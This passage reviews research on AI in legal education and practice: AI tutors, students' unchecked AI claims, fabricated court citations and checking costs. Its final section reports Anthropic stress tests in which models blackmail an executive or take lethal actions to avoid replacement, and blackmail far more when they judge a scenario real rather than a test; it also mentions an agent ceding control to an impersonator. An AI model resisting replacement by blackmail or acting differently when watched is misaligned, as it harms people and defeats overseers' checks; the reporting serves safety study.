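They concluded that newer models do not necessarily outperform older ones in every domain. The results support this. Each of 30 comparisons matched a newer model with the old one on a single conversation, and the newer model did better in 15, tied in five and did worse in ten. The three "reasoning" models, which spend longer working before they answer, did worse on average than the other three. Some models were also erratic. For example, o3-mini's best and worst replies to the same conversation were 3.5 points apart.

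But five of the six newer models scored higher on average than the 2023 model, three of them by more than a point out of five. Alimardani and Jane also write that the 2023 model matched or exceeded the newer ones in the first four conversations, but by their own scores all six newer models beat it in the fourth, most of them by a wide margin.

The averages are hard to interpret because the test could have favoured either the 2023 model or its successors. The researchers picked conversations in which the 2023 model had failed, which made it easier for later models to do better and left out any that the 2023 model handled well and later ones would have handled badly. But the researchers had also written and repeatedly adjusted the prompts for the 2023 model, which may have put the later models at a disadvantage. Five conversations can show that an upgrade sometimes makes a tutor worse, so teachers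 should test a new model before switching, but they are too few to predict how good AI tutors will become.

Later evidence is much more favourable to AI. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), Salinas, Frieders and colleagues had 16 American contracts professors write short answers to questions that students typically ask in office hours. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They preferred answers from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, to other professors' answers about 75% of the time. The preference held for both hypothetical cases and questions about what the law is.

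This study compared AI answers with human ones, whereas SmartTest's error rates had no human comparison. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%. An AI tutor that makes mistakes may therefore still be safer than some human teachers, a possibility that Alimardani and Jane had raised but could not test. However, the AI systems in this study only had to write one good answer, whereas SmartTest struggled most when it had to guide a student towards a solution over several turns without giving it away.

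Neither study measured whether students learned more, which would require a randomised trial. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran one with 334 university students preparing for an exam, described in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. One group had only a textbook, another could use an AI tutor after reading independently, and a third could use the tutor freely. The researchers report that the tutor improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading.

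A Taiwanese trial from March 2026 came closer to the idea of personalised learning. Everyone in an optional programming course had the same AI tutor, but some students got problems in an order adapted to them while others got them in a fixed order from easy to hard. The Hechinger Report cautions that the students were volunteers, many highly motivated and experienced in coding, so the approach may not work as well for those who most need help. Programming is also easier for an AI tutor to teach than criminal law, because a computer can check a student's code by running it but has no comparable test for an argument about self-defence.

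## Student assignments, verification drift and his public advice

Alimardani controlled the prompts in the exam study and the SmartTest trial, but for *Borderline disaster* (2025) he examined how students used generative AI in their own assignments. The students, who were taking his elective Law and Emerging Technologies, had to write a policy submission to government on the ethical and legal issues of self-driving vehicles. He encouraged them to use AI, but they had to support its claims with credible sources and attach a note on how they had used it.

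He also trained the students over a few sessions, in which they practised writing prompts, recognising the limits of the tools and checking output for accuracy, and received feedback on their attempts. Of the 72 students enrolled, 28 (39%) let him study their work. These volunteers may have been more careful than the rest of the class, because a student who knew that an assignment contained unchecked AI text had a reason to decline. But enthusiastic AI users may also have been more willing to take part, which could have had the opposite effect.

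Many students used AI well, to brainstorm, restructure an argument or simplify a difficult concept. Others submitted false or inaccurate AI-generated material. Alimardani's public descriptions of how many students ignored the training range from "several" to "a considerable number". In a group of 28, both could describe the same number, but they are too vague to calculate an error rate from.

### Real sources, wrong claims

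Alimardani wrote in LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, that students rarely cited wholly invented sources. More often, they cited a real source for something it did not contain.

One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas and so reduce the environmental impact of transport. The source made a narrower claim, that "TaxiBots combined with high-capacity public transport" could remove nine out of ten cars in a mid-sized European city. TaxiBots are self-driving taxis that several passengers share. The student left out the sharing and the public transport, and extended the result from one type of city to urban areas in general. Having fewer cars would also not necessarily reduce the environmental impact, since a small fleet of shared taxis could drive as far in total as the cars it replaced. A government relying on the submission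 might conclude that privately owned self-driving cars would greatly reduce the number of cars in cities.

Another student used AI to summarise a source on Caterpillar's self-driving mining trucks, and wrote that the trucks had moved more than 5 billion tons of material in the "2021–22 calendar year". The source included the 5 billion figure but not that period. A calendar year can't span two years, so an attentive reader could have spotted a problem without opening the source.

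In both cases, someone who searched the source for the number would have found it and might have stopped checking. The same problem affects legal citations. According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), checking only that a case exists may not reveal that it doesn't support the argument.

Alimardani initially overlooked several of the errors. He found them only by spending several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. At three hours each, checking all 72 assignments would take 216 hours, or more than five working weeks. He suspects that many other educators have missed similar errors, which seems likely because few markers have that much time. That a marker can miss such errors is the study's most useful finding because it holds whatever caused them, although it rests on one marker's experience. A teacher who has marked assignments in the usual way therefore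 has little basis for saying that students are using AI accurately.

### The case for verification drift

Alimardani used the concept of verification drift to explain why students who had practised checking AI output still submitted claims they hadn't checked. In verification drift, a user who starts out cautious gradually comes to feel that checking is unnecessary, because the text's authoritative tone and the accurate details around each error make it seem reliable.

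Alimardani infers, largely by elimination, that the students' caution faded while they worked. He had taught them about hallucinations, so ignorance alone can't explain the errors. They had also practised checking, so they had some idea how to do it. The errors they missed were fluent and plausible, which suggests that they judged the text by whether it made sense and did not go back to the source.

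That inference goes beyond his evidence. Alimardani did not track the students' trust over time, and a finished assignment can't show whether the student became complacent or was never cautious. It also can't show that AI caused every error, since students misread sources without AI too. He calls drift only "one possible explanation".

He uses the term less carefully later in the same article, where he applies it to busy lawyers who accept AI output because checking is a burden. A lawyer may knowingly risk an error to save time without trusting the output any more than before.

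Haste could also have caused the students' errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warning made students significantly more likely to check its summaries but had no significant effect on how often they checked its maths. Some participants blamed the time limit, while others said they had trusted AI's ability at maths from the start.

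Trusting AI from the start is closer to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, than to verification drift. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, and her colleagues gave people guidance on classifying images, but the guidance was right only half the time. Among participants who believed it came from AI, those who already had a positive attitude to the technology did worse.

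Some users try to check AI output but do it badly. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that 91.6% of the students surveyed endorsed verifying AI output, but one interviewee counted agreement between different AI responses as a check. Another interviewee had at first accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar area of tax law.

Studies that follow people over time offer mixed support for drift. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), an average of 12.2% of students reported no checking on individual assignments, but 61.4% reported none on their first team project. Checking partly recovered on the next two projects. Steady drift would not explain that recovery, so the setting seems to matter as well. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that people were more confident in their ability to check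 AI's work than their performance justified. This gap was present in all three waves of the study, so it didn't take time to develop.

The idea is still plausible, and *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) proposes a similar theory, in which users' beliefs and checking habits shift gradually without their noticing. Researchers could test Alimardani's idea directly by recording which claims students check as they work and asking them at intervals how much they trust the text. If he is right, checking should fall as trust rises. If haste is the cause, checking should fall near the deadline whether or not trust has changed. If automation bias is the cause, trust should be high from the beginning.

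### Advice to lawyers

Alimardani thinks lawyers face the same temptation as his students, and compares AI text to the Sirens' song in the *Odyssey*. Odysseus knew the song would overpower him, so he had himself tied to the mast in advance. Alimardani thinks lawyers should likewise prepare before they read AI output, because once they find it convincing they may see no need to check it.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales brought in a practice note on AI on 3 February 2025, and according to LSJ's *Generative AI uses and abuses in litigation*, the state's Land and Environment Court and District Court have adopted it. Williams, Roe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learned Friend or just a Large Language Model?* that rules still differ between courts elsewhere in Australia. Alimardani considers such guidance valuable but insufficient. He recommends hands-on training, possibly mandatory,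 and wants lawyers to study how their peers came to file invented material. He also advises scepticism about what AI companies claim their models can do in law, citing evidence that AI performed below the average law student, though newer models have since surpassed that level.

His own study gives little support to the main recommendation. The Wollongong students had hands-on exercises and feedback, but errors still appeared in their assignments. Alimardani accepts in the paper's abstract that instruction and guided practice alone may not be enough, and he calls for measures throughout a student's degree. But because the whole class received the training, the study can't show whether it reduced errors or whether more training would.

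Some evidence supports teaching through past mistakes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students. Those who had encountered invented citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for manual checking, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. However, people who check more also find more invented citations, so the careful habits may have come first.

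Alimardani then examined the problem in the courts with Michael Legg and Vicki McNamara of UNSW's Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession. In their *UNSW Law Journal* article *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they ask why lawyers and people representing themselves misuse AI. They point to human psychology, including automation bias and verification drift, and consider four remedies: education, certification, sanctions and prohibition.

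How well each remedy works depends partly on why people fail to check. Certification, in which someone declares that they have verified a document, could interrupt drift by forcing a decision just before filing. But *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that a certificate shows only that a review took place, not that it was effective. Sanctions might deter a lawyer who knowingly skips the checks, but have less effect on one who believes the citations are real. A ban would be hard to enforce where nobody can tell that a party has used AI, and it would give up the more accessible legal services that Legg, McNamara and Alimardani hope AI can provide.

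A warning can achieve very little. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again. According to one of the justices, he then cited more of them "at the end of the very next sentence". He had just learned that AI had misled him, so a gradual loss of caution does not convincingly explain the new citations.

### The scale of the problem in court

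The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) counts 520 court and tribunal cases in ten jurisdictions between January 2023 and September 2025, including 319 in the United States and 87 in Australia. McNamara led the research, which includes a case if the official record notes suspected or confirmed use of generative AI in a party's material. That definition covers more than misuse, although UNSW's announcement describes all 520 cases as misuse.

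The count also misses cases, because some errors go undetected and courts do not publish every decision. Comparisons between countries are unreliable because filings in American federal courts are widely available to the public, so people can find AI errors there that would stay hidden in Australia.

Of the 87 Australian cases, 68 involved people representing themselves and only ten involved legal professionals. Verification drift can affect only people who start out cautious, and many people without a lawyer may never have known that a chatbot can invent a case. A plain warning could help them more than Alimardani's results with trained students suggest.

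Newer figures are much higher. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that by October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year. That is roughly 400 a quarter. Damien Charlotin, who maintains a database of such cases, gave Scientific American a similar figure in the spring, saying that growth had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter.

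### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Thorough checking would prevent many of these cases, but it takes time. Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal academic at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any gain in efficiency from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output, so AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible. For example, if AI cuts a five-hour research task to one hour but checking the result takes four hours, the lawyer has saved no time. Yuvaraj describes this argument as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

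Alimardani claims only that, for certain tasks, using AI and then checking everything may take longer than traditional research. The hours he spent checking students' assignments make this believable, but he was checking them against sources he had not chosen. A lawyer who had already read the sources would probably be faster.

A practitioner's critique, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that Yuvaraj has no data on whether AI research takes longer to check than any other kind. Lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, and the critic thinks that editing a rough draft is faster than starting from nothing. A reader replied that it can take a long time to establish that a case does not exist, and that lawyers avoid this work if they find cases in textbooks and legal databases.

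The answer depends on how often a tool fails and at which tasks. *From Process to Evidence* argues that a lawyer with good test results could concentrate on the tool's weak points, while one without them has to check everything or accept the risk. Yuvaraj's hypothesis is therefore most convincing for tools whose reliability nobody has measured on the task at hand.

### Hallucination Lab and other teaching games

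In April 2026, Western Sydney University announced three prototypes from a group of law academics that Alimardani leads. In Hallucination Lab, a classroom game, students try to identify AI-generated hallucinations in activities designed by their teachers. In The Arena, students apply a philosopher's perspective to a legal case and receive feedback in that philosopher's voice. In HomeRun, students race each other to the correct answer.

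The group uses generative AI as a "technical collaborator" to build the games, so that academics can change them in response to students' feedback without depending on a commercial platform. This continues the aim of Safe-to-Fail AI. The university said the group was examining the use of the games in teaching but reported no results.

Hallucination Lab addresses the problem Alimardani found in the assignments, but its players know they are looking for errors, whereas a student writing an essay has to decide whether to look at all. The game may therefore make students better at spotting hallucinations without making them check more often. The group could test this by giving players and non-players the same assignment some weeks later and comparing their sources. The Arena also carries a risk, since a model imitating a philosopher could express views the philosopher never held.

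### AI systems that deceive

In September 2025, Alimardani wrote for The Conversation about AI systems that lie to their users. In the article, he uses "alignment" in the AI-safety sense of consistency with human values, which is broader than the sense used in his education studies. A model that helps a user commit fraud may follow instructions perfectly and still violate human values.

His main example is a set of stress tests by the AI company Anthropic. In one, a model managed a fictional company's email and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace it with a model that shared that outlook. It also learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model had to either accept being replaced or do something harmful,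 such as blackmail.

Alimardani reports that 12 of 16 models chose blackmail more than half the time, which matches Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. He also says that seven of 16 chose actions leading to the executive's death in over half their trials. Anthropic published results for only ten models in that test, after excluding those that seemed to misunderstand the scenario, so the correct figure is seven of ten, a higher proportion than he suggests.

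His explanation is less accurate than his figures. He presents the harmful behaviour as a response to a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement together, but Anthropic tested the two separately and found that either could be enough. Most models still blackmailed at least occasionally when the only pressure was replacement by a model with the same goals. None did when there was neither pressure.

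Alimardani also writes that current systems "lack the ability to weigh or reconcile conflicting priorities", which is too strong. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when Anthropic told it not to use personal affairs as leverage. That is still alarmingly high, but a model that could not weigh priorities at all would not have changed its behaviour so much.

Alimardani says the scenarios were fictional. Anthropic calls the lethal one "extremely contrived", and at the time of its report it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The tests are good evidence that safety training could fail under pressure, but they can't show how often it would fail in an ordinary office.

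He advises people not to give AI access to their data or let it perform tasks for them until they are "certain there are no significant risks". Tests of AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf, partly support his caution. Bau Lab (2026) describes one agent that gave control of its system to someone impersonating its owner, and another that rejected more than 14 attempts to slip it malicious instructions.

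Taken literally, though, his advice would rule out agents indefinitely, because nobody can be certain that a complex system carries no significant risk. It also fits poorly with his view in LSJ that almost every lawyer will use generative AI at some point. Anthropic itself recommends caution about giving models sensitive information in roles with little human oversight, which is easier advice to follow.

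Alimardani also urges the public to ask what safety work companies have done, not only what their products can do. He reasons that companies will invest more in safety if they see that customers value it as much as performance. But he acknowledges that good test results can mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the blackmail scenario was real before acting. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested.
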